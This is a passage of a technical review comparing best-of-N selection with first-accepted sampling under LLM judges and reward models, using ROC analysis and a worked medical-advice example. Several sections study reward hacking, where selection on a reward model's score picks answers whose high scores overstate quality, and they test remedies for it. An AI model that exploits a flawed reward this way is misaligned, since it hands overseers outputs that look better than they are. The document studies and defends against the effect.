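Best-of-N has no threshold, so its success depends on the whole distribution of scores. Group the scores into bands from lowest to highest. Let *R*(*b*) be the chance that a draft scores in band *b* or below, and let *q*(*b*) be the share of drafts in band *b* that are correct. All N drafts score in band *b* or below with probability *R*(*b*)^N, so the highest score falls exactly in band *b* with probability *R*(*b*)^N − *R*(*b* − 1)^N. If the service breaks ties at random,

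P(correct output) = Σ [*R*(*b*)^N − *R*(*b* − 1)^N] × *q*(*b*),

where the sum runs over all bands and *R* is zero below the lowest one. Iyengar also gives a version for continuous scores.

The 100 labelled drafts from the medical service can serve as an example if we assume that every question has the same mix of good and bad drafts and that the judge gives whole-number scores. The table groups the drafts into the bands between the three thresholds.

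| Score | Acceptable drafts | Unacceptable drafts | Share acceptable | Chance that the best of five scores here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | 20 | 3 | 87% | 73% |
| 7–8 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 22% |
| 5–6 | 6 | 18 | 25% | 5% |
| 0–4 | 2 | 30 | 6% | 0.3% |

Multiplying the last two columns in each row and adding the products gives a success rate of 77% for best-of-5, compared with 40% for a single draft. With ten drafts, the rate is 85%. As N grows, the winner almost always comes from the top band, so the success rate approaches 87%, the precision at the top of the scores.

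The accuracy of first-accepted sampling is capped at the judge's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, whereas the accuracy of best-of-N approaches that of the highest-scored answers as N grows. The highest-scored answers are usually correct more often than accepted answers as a whole, but this isn't guaranteed. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style maths problems, Iyengar found that the answer scored highest by a combination of judges and reward models was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when picking among answers that judges accepted. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the top-scored answer was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for answers that passed a single judge call. The scores and verdicts came from different systems, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the decision rule.

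### Comparing the two rules on the same scores

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, compare best-of-N with first-accepted sampling when both use the same judge and the same scores. They remove the cap on the number of drafts, so first-accepted sampling always returns something in the end, and adjust the threshold instead. Since the gate accepts each draft with probability *s*, the average number of drafts is

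*C* = 1/*s* = 1/(*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)),

and the accuracy is the precision, *a*/*s*, which also equals *Ctp*. Raising the threshold moves the gate down the ROC curve towards the origin, where it accepts almost nothing. That makes *C* larger and normally makes the output more accurate.

For best-of-N, the accuracy depends on the whole ROC curve. If *t*(*f*) is the true acceptance rate at false acceptance rate *f*, a gate at that point rejects a draft with probability

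ψ(*f*) = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *p*(1 − *t*(*f*)),

and the accuracy of best-of-N is

1 − (1 − *p*)N ∫ ψ(*f*)^(N−1) d*f*, with *f* running from 0 to 1.

For a perfect judge, the formula for best-of-N accuracy reduces to the coverage formula. For two drafts, accuracy depends only on *p* and the area under the curve. In the medical example, where the area is 0.86, best-of-2 has an accuracy of 57%.

The main theorem is that first-accepted sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N whenever both use the same average number of drafts and the ROC curve is concave. A concave curve never gets steeper from left to right, so a higher score never makes a draft less likely to be correct. With a perfect judge and *p* = 0.2, first-accepted sampling needs five drafts on average and is always right, while best-of-5 is right 67% of the time. First-accepted sampling might need one draft for one question and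 fifteen for another. Best-of-5 generates five for each, so it wastes four drafts on the first question and stops before reaching a correct draft on the second.

When the judge is imperfect, the proof compares the score a draft must beat under each rule. Under best-of-N, this threshold is the highest score among the other N − 1 drafts. It varies by luck, but a new draft has on average a 1 in N chance of beating it. First-accepted sampling with an average of N drafts also gives each draft a 1 in N chance, but its threshold is fixed. When the best-of-N threshold happens to be lower than the fixed one, many more bad drafts get through. When it is higher, only a few more are kept out, because a concave curve has diminishing returns. By Jensen's inequality, a varying threshold therefore lets through, on average, at least as many bad drafts as a fixed one.

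The medical example has a concave curve, so the theorem applies:

| Average number of drafts | Best-of-N | First-accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 57% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 78% |
| 5 | 77% | 87% |
| 10 | 85% | 87% |
| Unlimited | 87% | 87% |

To average exactly two or three drafts, the gate has to switch at random between neighbouring thresholds. With a threshold of 9, it reaches 87% after an average of only 4.3 drafts. More drafts don't help after that, because these scores don't separate the drafts in the top band.

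Both rules reach the same limit because both end up returning drafts from the very top of the scores. If *m* is the slope of the ROC curve at the origin, that limit is

*mp* / (*mp* + 1 − *p*).

*Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) explains that the slope at any threshold equals the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a correct draft is than an incorrect one to receive that score. Half of the service's acceptable drafts score 9 or 10, but only 5% of the unacceptable ones do, so *m* = 10. Multiplying the original odds of 40 to 60 by 10 gives 400 to 60, so the limit is 87%. If some correct drafts outscore every incorrect one, the curve starts above the origin and the limit is 100%.

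Dorner and colleagues also connect the limit to training. Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for outputs that the gate accepts and penalise it for moving away from its original behaviour. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the best policy becomes identical to first-accepted sampling. The trained model's accuracy would therefore equal the gate's precision, and the model would reproduce the errors that the gate lets through.

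The theorem compares two decision rules that use the same scores, so it does not show that asking for pointwise scores is better than asking for pairwise comparisons. A judge may distinguish drafts better when it sees two together, as Singh and colleagues found for software fixes. Comparisons would then rank the drafts better than scores would, and best-of-N based on comparisons could beat first-accepted sampling based on scores.

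It also matters that the theorem fixes the average number of drafts and not the maximum. Iyengar compared the rules with the same maximum, using a software agent's attempts at real coding issues and a language model that estimated whether each attempt was correct. With two or more attempts, returning the top-scored one beat every threshold tested. The medical example gives the same result if the service draws at most five drafts:

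| Rule | Correct | Wrong | No output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-5 | 77% | 23% | 0% |
| First of five to score 7 or more | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| First of five to score 9 or more | 63% | 10% | 27% |

Best-of-5 sends the most correct answers because it never leaves a question unanswered, but the gate with a threshold of 9 sends fewer than half as many wrong answers as best-of-5. Iyengar counted an abstention as a failure, which suits a coding benchmark but not a service that can call on a clinician.

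### Why small trials do not predict large ones

Dorner and colleagues prove that a steady improvement with two or three drafts per question is not a safe basis for predicting how well a judge will work with many. The results depend mostly on the judge's ability to reject clearly bad drafts when there are few drafts, but on which drafts get the very highest scores when there are many. These correspond to opposite ends of the ROC curve, and knowing one end helps very little in predicting the other.

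If the judge had used a scale fine enough to separate the 23 drafts that scored 9 or 10, the three unacceptable ones might have scored highest or lowest among them.

| Drafts per question | Best-of-N, bad drafts at the top of the band | Best-of-N, bad drafts at the bottom of the band |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | 58% |
| 10 | 71% | 93% |
| 100 | 5% | almost 100% |

A trial of reasonable size would not detect a one-point difference with two drafts, yet with 100 drafts one of these judges is nearly perfect and the other is nearly always wrong. More generally, the theorem shows that for any imperfect judge, any finite range of N and any margin of error, there are other judges whose best-of-N results stay within that margin of the first judge's over that range, but whose accuracy goes to 0% or 100% as N increases further.

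A concave ROC curve rules out collapse, because best-of-N accuracy then never falls as N grows, but accuracy may still stop improving or rise to 100%. To predict results with many drafts, the designer has to label drafts that received very high scores, including enough unacceptable ones to estimate how often such drafts score that high. Three unacceptable drafts out of 23 are far too few for that estimate.

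### Tests on maths problems

Dorner and colleagues tested the theory on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on MATH-500, with small and medium-sized open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Llama families. In most tests, the judge reasoned about each answer and scored it from 0 to 10 five times, and the answer's final score was the average of the five.

For a handful of GSM8K questions, they generated and scored 1,000 answers each, estimated the ROC curve, and compared the accuracies it predicted with simulations of both rules. The predictions closely matched the simulations. On one question, best-of-N accuracy was almost the same with different judges up to N = 3 and then diverged. But the ROC curves and the simulations used the same 1,000 answers, so the match confirms the algebra but doesn't test whether a curve estimated in advance would predict the results for new answers.

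The second test used every question in both test sets, with Qwen3-1.7B writing the answers and Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-32B judging them. If the judge rejected 25 answers to a question, first-accepted sampling stopped and the question counted as wrong. First-accepted sampling was still more accurate than best-of-N when the average number of answers was low, but best-of-N caught up as that number grew. On GSM8K, the two judges gave the same accuracy with few answers but noticeably different accuracy with more.

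The theorem covers one question at a time, but this test covers whole sets of questions. First-accepted sampling draws more answers for questions where the gate keeps rejecting them. This could have hurt its results, since the model may be unable to answer many of those questions correctly, but it kept its advantage. Both test sets have short answers that a program can check, and the models are weak by current standards, so the size of the advantage may be different for medical advice.

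### Running time and the choice of threshold

Dorner and colleagues suggest that first-accepted sampling has received little attention as a way to improve answers because its running time varies and it is hard to run in parallel. Suppose the medical service takes ten seconds to write and judge each draft. Best-of-5 can process all five drafts at once and answer in about ten seconds. First-accepted sampling with a threshold of 9 takes 43 seconds on average if it works on one draft at a time, and 7% of patients wait more than 100 seconds.

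A compromise is to draw drafts in parallel batches of five and stop after the first batch with an accepted draft. If the service then picks at random among the accepted drafts in that batch, its accuracy stays at 87%. It needs an average of 1.4 batches, or about 14 seconds, and 6.9 drafts. Drawing one at a time would take only 4.3 drafts, but best-of-7 uses about as many drafts as batching and is right only 82% of the time.

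The other practical difficulty is choosing the threshold, which controls the cost only indirectly. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, set a separate threshold for each prompt, since reward models have no common scale across prompts. They treat the problem as one of optimal stopping. If the distribution of scores *v* for a prompt is known and each draft costs *c*, the best rule is to stop at the first score of at least τ, where

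E[max(0, *v* − τ)] = *c*.

At this threshold, the expected improvement from one more draft equals its cost. Since the distribution isn't known in practice, the method estimates the threshold from the drafts so far and biases the estimate upward to avoid stopping too soon. On two sets of chatbot prompts, it achieved the same reward as best-of-N with 15% to 35% fewer drafts.

This saves money but doesn't provide the kind of gate the medical service needs. Kalayci and colleagues define a good score relative to the other scores for the same prompt, with the 99th percentile as the benchmark, so the method is best understood as a cheaper form of ranking.

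### A rare harm that ranks first

The theorem's assumption of a concave ROC curve fails in the case that should worry the medical service most, when the judge always prefers harmful drafts to the rest, perhaps because they confidently give patients the permission they want. If 1% of drafts are harmful, best-of-100 returns a harmful draft whenever the batch contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

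Suppose 1% of drafts are harmful, and a gate that checks separately for harm wrongly accepts 5% of those and accepts 90% of safe ones. The probability that a draft is harmful and accepted is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, and the probability that it is safe and accepted is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. If the service sends the first accepted draft, the chance that it is harmful is 0.0005/0.8915, or 0.06%. If the service instead draws 100 drafts, gates them and sends the highest-ranked one that passes, and the ranker places harmful drafts above safe ones, the chance is 1 − 0.9995^100, or 4.9%.

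| Rule | Chance of a harmful output |
|---|---|
| Send the first draft unchecked | 1% |
| Best-of-100 | 63% |
| First draft that the gate accepts | 0.06% |
| Gate 100 drafts, then send the top-ranked | 4.9% |

With 100 drafts, a harmful output is about 87 times as likely if the drafts that pass the gate are ranked and the best is sent than if the first to pass is sent. Gating and ranking 100 drafts is even riskier than sending the first draft unchecked, while gating and ranking 20 is about as risky. To reduce the risk with 100 drafts to 1%, the gate would have to miss only 1% of harmful drafts instead of 5%.

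This can also happen when the gate's misses are concentrated on a few questions. Suppose the gate rejects every harmful draft on 95% of questions and none on the other 5%. Gating 100 drafts and returning the highest-ranked one that passes then yields a harmful draft 3.2% of the time, while returning the first accepted draft still does so 0.06% of the time.

First-accepted sampling is safer here because the gate tests for harm. If the service instead gated on the judge's preference scores, with the threshold set to accept one draft in 100, it would accept exactly the harmful 1% and return a harmful draft every time. That is worse than best-of-100, which returns a harmless draft when none of the 100 is harmful.

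The example assumes the worst-case ranking. If harmful drafts ranked no higher or lower than others, best-of-100 would return a harmful draft 1% of the time, the same rate as sending the first draft. The service can estimate how often its top-ranked draft is harmful by having doctors read the top-ranked draft from many large batches, rather than a random sample of drafts, which would contain very few harmful ones.

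## What happens when more candidates are drawn

According to the formulas, drawing more drafts can raise accuracy, have no effect, or make a rare harmful draft the usual output. Experiments have found all three outcomes, and which one occurs depends largely on whether the selector is a set of unit tests, a trained reward model or a prompted judge.

### Unit tests when a mistake has a cost

Stroebl and colleagues measured what happens when wrong answers are penalized, though the models they used are now obsolete. They selected programs using the unit tests that come with HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, and used a larger set of hidden tests to determine which programs were correct. Each model wrote 200 programs per problem, and the system submitted the first one that passed the HumanEval tests. A correct program earned one point, an incorrect one lost *c* points, and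 submitting nothing earned zero.

With *c* = 4, the best limit was at most five attempts for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models tested, even though computation was free. When *c* was high enough, the best limit was zero, because submitting an answer lost points on average.

The earlier rule explains both results. Another attempt is worthwhile only if a program accepted on that attempt has a better than *c*/(1 + *c*) chance of being correct, which is 80% for *c* = 4. Programs accepted on late attempts were correct less often than that because they came mostly from hard problems. False acceptances rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

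They also found that weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. Iyengar found that HumanEval's tests accepted only 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B but 31% of those from GPT-4o. These findings can both be true if the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs. For example, suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time, the strong one is right 90% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program. Then about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

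Reward models show a similar effect. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 accepted more wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-70B than from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The pattern disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. A service that upgrades the model writing its drafts should therefore remeasure its gate's error rates.

### Answers accepted after many attempts

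*Mining or Synthesis?* measured how often maths answers are wrong when they are accepted only after many attempts. It grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic verifier accepted an answer. Human experts and two language models then rechecked a sample of the accepted answers. The table shows the share they found to be wrong.

| Attempts needed | Wrong according to human experts | Wrong according to DS-R1-Qwen-32B | Wrong according to Qwen2.5-72B-IT |
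|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.0% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35.0% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49.0% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

By the experts' count, 72% of answers accepted after two attempts were right and 28% were wrong, so submitting one is worthwhile as long as the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 2.6 times the benefit of a right one. For answers accepted after five to eight attempts, the limit is about 1.04 times. These error rates are high partly because the paper focuses on lucky guesses, where the final answer is right but the reasoning is flawed.

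Both language models detected the upward trend, but one reported about half as many errors as the experts and the other about a quarter as many. A designer who used either model to audit a gate would greatly underestimate its false acceptances.

Late acceptances may also harm training. The paper trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Drawing 16 samples per problem instead of 2 tripled the number of pairs, but the average score on five maths benchmarks fell slightly, from 21.7 to 20.7. The paper attributes the drop to lucky guesses, but it also argues that learning from rare answers requires larger and less stable changes to the model, and this comparison can't separate the two causes.

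### Why best-of-N can rise and then fall

Drawing more candidates can make the output worse when a trained reward model picks among them. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B answer the grade-school math problems in GSM8K and returned the answer that a small reward model called OASST scored highest. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. Researchers call this reward hacking or over-optimization. The chosen answer's score keeps rising as more candidates are drawn, but it increasingly overstates the answer's quality.

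Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the pattern with a bound that has two terms. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on ordinary candidates, with quality measured from 0 to 1. Let *D* measure how rarely the generator produces the good answers that the system hopes to match. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected shortfall from those good answers is at most

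*D*/N + √(Nε²).

The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows because best-of-N can return a given answer up to N times as often as a single draw would, so the average squared error among returned answers can be up to N times as large as among single draws.

The earlier example of harmful drafts shows how this happens. Suppose 1% of drafts are harmful and worth 0, and the judge scores them 1 but scores every other draft correctly. The average squared error is only 0.01, yet best-of-100 returns a harmful draft 63% of the time.

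The bound is smallest when N is proportional to (*D*/ε)^(2/3), so making ε eight times smaller makes the best N four times larger. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N does deteriorate at the rate of the second term in some cases. But a designer can't use the bound to predict the turning point for a particular judge without knowing *D* and ε, which both vary from prompt to prompt.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that true quality under best-of-N either moves in one direction as N grows or changes direction exactly once. Quality can therefore improve steadily, decline steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

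The theorem is stated for any measure of true quality, which is too general. Suppose the lowest-scoring half of drafts are all bad, the next 40% are all good, the next 9.9% are all bad and the top 0.1% are all good. Best-of-N then returns a good draft 40% of the time with one draft, 61% with three, 5% with 50 and 63% with 1,000, so the success rate rises, falls and rises again. The curve does have a single peak if quality rises with the score up to some point and falls beyond it. This plausibly describes many reward models, but a designer has to check that it holds.

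### Remedies for over-optimization

The simplest remedy is to stop at the number of candidates where true quality peaks. HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, finds this number using candidates that have both reward-model scores and true quality labels. It can also tune a softer version of best-of-N that picks each candidate with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). When λ = 0, every candidate is equally likely to be picked, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-N.

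In one test, Khalaf and colleagues used 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the score misleading only for the top few per cent. Even when only the top 5% of scores were misleading, the tuned version achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N with about 50 or more candidates. In a second test, small reward models imitated a larger one, whose scores served as the measure of true quality. When a small model's scores were consistently misleading, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the scores.

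Huang and colleagues change the selection rule so that a high score no longer guarantees a win. Their method finds the level λ at which the average of max(0, score − λ) equals a chosen constant β. This is the equation that Kalayci and colleagues used to decide when to stop drawing, with β in place of the cost of a draft. The method then goes through the candidates and accepts each with probability

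(score − λ) / (maximum score − λ),

or never if its score is below λ, and returns the first one accepted. It is a form of first-accepted sampling with a gate that is partly random.

In the example with 1% harmful drafts, suppose the harmless ones all score 0.7 and β is 0.2. The method then returns a harmful draft about 2.5% of the time, no matter how many drafts are available. That is far lower than 63% but still higher than the 1% from sending the first draft unchecked.

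Huang and colleagues compared this method with best-of-8,192, using answers from the small model Phi-3-Mini. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over a single answer. The margins of error are about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 to 6 points on MMLU (maths and chemistry questions) and MATH.

| Reward model | GSM8K: best-of-N | GSM8K: remedy | MMLU: best-of-N | MMLU: remedy | MATH: best-of-N | MATH: remedy |
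|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 25.4 | 24.5 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7B) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The remedy did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many of the differences are within the margin of error, and Huang and colleagues used the best β for each comparison. Choosing a better reward model mattered more. On GSM8K, replacing OASST with Armo-RM added about 19 points under ordinary best-of-N, while the remedy added 6.5 points with OASST and none with Armo-RM. Even with 8,192 candidates, best-of-N beat a single answer in ten of the twelve cases, so a decline is not inevitable at practical values of N.

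Yu and colleagues' remedy, which they call caution, lowers the score of unusual answers. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network makes larger errors on answers unlike those it has seen, and the system subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward. They trained the network on GSM8K problems only and tested it on three benchmarks:

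| Selector | GSM8K: peak | GSM8K: N = 512 | MATH-500: peak | MATH-500: N = 512 | BigBench-Hard: peak | BigBench-Hard: N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Caution alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

At N = 512, caution raised accuracy on GSM8K by 9.6 points. Accuracy with caution still fell 1.5 points from its peak, although Yu and colleagues write that it rises steadily with N. On the two harder benchmarks, caution worked better without the reward model, whose scores had become misleading.

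Part of the gain may come from filtering out badly formatted answers. In Yu and colleagues' main example, the reward model gave a top score to a long answer that was wrong and ignored the required format, and caution penalised it. Caution also relies on typical answers being good. If ibuprofen is listed as safe for the patient on warfarin in nearly every draft, caution would penalise the unusual draft that correctly lists it as unsafe.

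### Prompted judges for which more candidates helped

Zhang and colleagues found no decline with prompted judges, though they tested at most 40 candidates. Two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, scored answers to medical and scientific questions, and the system returned the highest-scoring answer. The average gain over a single answer rose from 7.8 points with 4 candidates to 17.2 points with 40. The average quality of the candidates stayed about the same, so the gain came from selection.

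A larger language model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the chosen answers. If it shares the judges' weaknesses, such as overrating thorough but mistaken advice, the measured gain would grow as the judges chose more answers with those flaws. This risk is especially clear for GPT-OSS-20B, which comes from the same family as the grader. The result shows that with more candidates, the judges found answers that another model rated more highly, but only human labels could show how much of the gain was real.

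The relationship between the judge and the model that writes the answers (the generator) also matters. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks with known answers, including maths, logic puzzles and factual questions. The judges reasoned about each answer and then called it correct or incorrect. The researchers measured "verifier gain", the judge's precision minus the generator's accuracy, which is the most that first-accepted sampling can gain with unlimited attempts. In real resampling with 144 pairs of models, verifier gain predicted the improvement much better with a limit of ten attempts than with three.

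Judging helped least when models checked their own answers and most when they checked answers from another model family. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family. Lu and colleagues suggest that the newer reasoning models gain little from judging their own answers because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

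The comparison between families may exaggerate the benefit of an outside judge, because the gain also depends on how good the generator is. A judge with a true acceptance rate of 90% and a false acceptance rate of 30% raises the share of correct answers among those accepted by 27 points if the generator is right 40% of the time, but by only 6 points if it is right 90% of the time. A strong model judging other families will often be checking weaker generators, so its gains will tend to be larger. The higher false acceptance rate within families is more direct evidence that a judge finds familiar mistakes harder to spot. For the medical service, a judge from another family is a sensible first choice, but the service should compare possible judges on drafts from its own generator.

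### Dividing a budget between drafts and checks

A designer with a fixed budget also has to decide which model should write the drafts, how many to draw and how strictly to check them. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, estimates acceptance rates and the spread of difficulty from labelled examples, predicts the success of each possible plan, and picks the plan with the highest prediction. Iyengar compared SPLIT's choice with the plan that turned out best on new tasks. The table shows by how many percentage points SPLIT's choice fell short of that plan, along with a simple rule that did badly in the same setting.

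| Task | Selector | SPLIT's loss | Simple rule | Rule's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Simulated gate | 0.54 | Always use the strongest model | 12.35 |
| CodeContests (programming) | Unit tests | 0.62 | Use the most accurate model for its cost | 3.74 |
| GPQA (science questions) | Prompted judges | 0.02 | Always ask for nine verdicts per answer | 3.84 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software issues) | Model that scores code changes | 0.33 | Always use a threshold of 0.5 | 2.62 |

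In every setting, SPLIT came within 0.02 to 0.8 points of the best choice. Using the strongest model failed on MATH because a small budget was too small for even one of its answers but enough for three from a smaller model.

In the software experiment, requiring a score of at least 0.5 cut the share of issues resolved with a single attempt from 32.5% to 25.1%, because this gate rejected some correct changes and there was no second attempt. Returning nothing counted as a failure, as in Iyengar's comparison of the two decision rules. SPLIT used no gate for one attempt, a lenient gate for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

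The method needs many labels, even though its pilot is described as small. The standard pilot used 32 answers to each of half the tasks, or about 10,000 labelled answers for GPQA. These are easy to label with an answer key, but doctors would have to read every draft. The losses in the table are for the best-suited versions of SPLIT. On the software issues, a simpler version that assumed the same error rates for every issue lost 2.36 points, hardly better than the fixed threshold.

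### Finding the turning point in one's own data

The judge's scores can't reveal a turning point, because the highest score in a batch never falls as the batch grows. The designer has to plot labelled quality against N. Suppose the medical service draws 64 drafts for each of 100 past questions and the judge scores them all. Labelling all 6,400 would be a huge job, but Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, point out that most of the labels are unnecessary. As the drafts arrive, the one that best-of-N would return changes only when a new draft beats every earlier one. If there are no ties, the Nth draft does this with probability 1/N, so doctors need to read only

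1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/64 ≈ 4.7

drafts per question, or about 470 in all. For each N, the share of questions whose current top draft is acceptable gives one point on the curve.

The highest point on that curve may be highest by luck, especially since the designer picks it after seeing all 64. For a benchmark of 100 questions, Sarkar and Baichoo calculate that a standard method needs 192,000 answers to estimate all 64 points simultaneously to within about 3 percentage points, while their own method needed 79,133. That precision holds only for the same 100 questions, and the service's future patients will ask new ones. With 100 questions and an accuracy of 80%, the choice of questions alone creates a margin of error of up to 8 percentage points.

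A small peak therefore means little, and it is reasonable to choose the smallest N whose result is not clearly worse than the best. This N will often be small. Sarkar and Baichoo found that, across 185 sets of scored answers, the median curve was within about 3 points of its best value by N = 10.

For first-accepted sampling, the service should instead record the attempt on which the gate first accepts a draft and have doctors label that draft. It should stop drawing once the share of acceptable drafts falls below *c*/(1 + *c*). Late acceptances are rare, so the service will probably have to group later attempts, for example five to eight.

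Extending either curve beyond the tested range is risky, so a service that plans to draw 50 drafts per patient should run its tests with 50 drafts. With a simulated gate, a power law fitted to 32 samples per problem missed the true success rate by an average of 7.6 percentage points at larger sample counts, up to 8,192, while Iyengar's formula missed by 1.9. When the system returned the top-scored code change, the power law was more accurate, with an average error of 1.6 points compared with 3.3 for the formula.

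## Asking the judge again, or asking several judges

The medical service could collect extra verdicts instead of generating extra drafts, either by asking one judge about each draft several times or by asking several models. At a threshold of 7, its gate accepts 80% of acceptable drafts and 20% of unacceptable ones. If it took the majority of seven independent verdicts with these error rates, it would accept 97% of acceptable drafts and 3% of unacceptable ones. Under the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, a majority of enough voters is almost never wrong, provided that each voter is right more often than not and their mistakes are unrelated.

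Verdicts on the same draft are not independent. If a judge model lacks the information that ibuprofen is risky with warfarin, every run will probably accept a draft that recommends ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin. Combining more runs reduces only the error that varies from run to run, so the combined verdict gets closer to the judge's usual answer, which may be wrong.

### How many votes a panel is worth

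If every pair of votes has correlation *r*, the average of *n* votes is only as precise as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. This effective number of votes can never exceed 1/*r*, however many verdicts the service buys.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, estimated *r* by having one model judge the same pairs of answers repeatedly. It was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models. Seven votes are equivalent to about 1.04 independent votes at *r* = 0.95 and 1.35 at *r* = 0.7. For the smallest Qwen3 model, accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Correlation limits the harm from voting as well as the benefit, because five independent votes from a judge that is right less than half the time would have lowered its accuracy, in this case to about 43%.

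Using different models helps, but less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so their nine votes were worth only 2.18 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

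Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine votes were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. Choosing judges from different companies helped little, since the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, extended the panel to 32 models and still found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. They also improved panels of the most accurate judges by replacing one or two members with judges that ranked 15th to 32nd in individual accuracy. Panel accuracy still rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points, because the strong judges had tended to make the same mistakes. Finding such swaps requires labelled examples.

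Judges may also share an error because they share a criterion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 84 errors that one judge had made with high confidence and gave the same cases to three language models. The models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected if the errors were independent. One explanation the paper offers is that the written criterion clearly supported one answer and the human label gave another. In that case, the service should rewrite the criterion, because more judges would repeat the error.

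Panels look better when compared with an average judge than with the best one. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that groups of three judges with different models and settings had 37.0% less bias than the average single judge when rating sentiment, and 34.6% less when rating toxicity. Kohli instead compared panels with the best single judge. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-judge majority was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%. A panel therefore mainly helps a designer who has no labels avoid picking a bad judge.

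### When a majority lowers precision

A majority vote can make a gate less precise because it amplifies whichever verdict a single call is more likely to give. In Iyengar's model, each draft has its own probability of being accepted on a single call. If that probability is 70% for a convincing wrong draft, a majority of nine calls accepts the draft 90% of the time. If it is 30%, the majority accepts the draft only 10% of the time.

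Let *T*ₖ and *F*ₖ be the true and false acceptance rates of a majority of *k* verdicts. For a given *p*, precision depends only on the ratio of these rates, so *k* verdicts give lower precision than one exactly when

*F*ₖ/*F*₁ > *T*ₖ/*T*₁,

that is, when voting multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. A rise in false acceptances is not enough by itself, because true acceptances may rise more.

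Iyengar checked this condition with eight judges, sending each call to one of them at random. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers, a factor of 1.052, and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers, a factor of 1.026. The condition therefore held. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA the condition did not hold, because the acceptance rate was multiplied by 0.75 for wrong answers and by 1.07 for correct ones.

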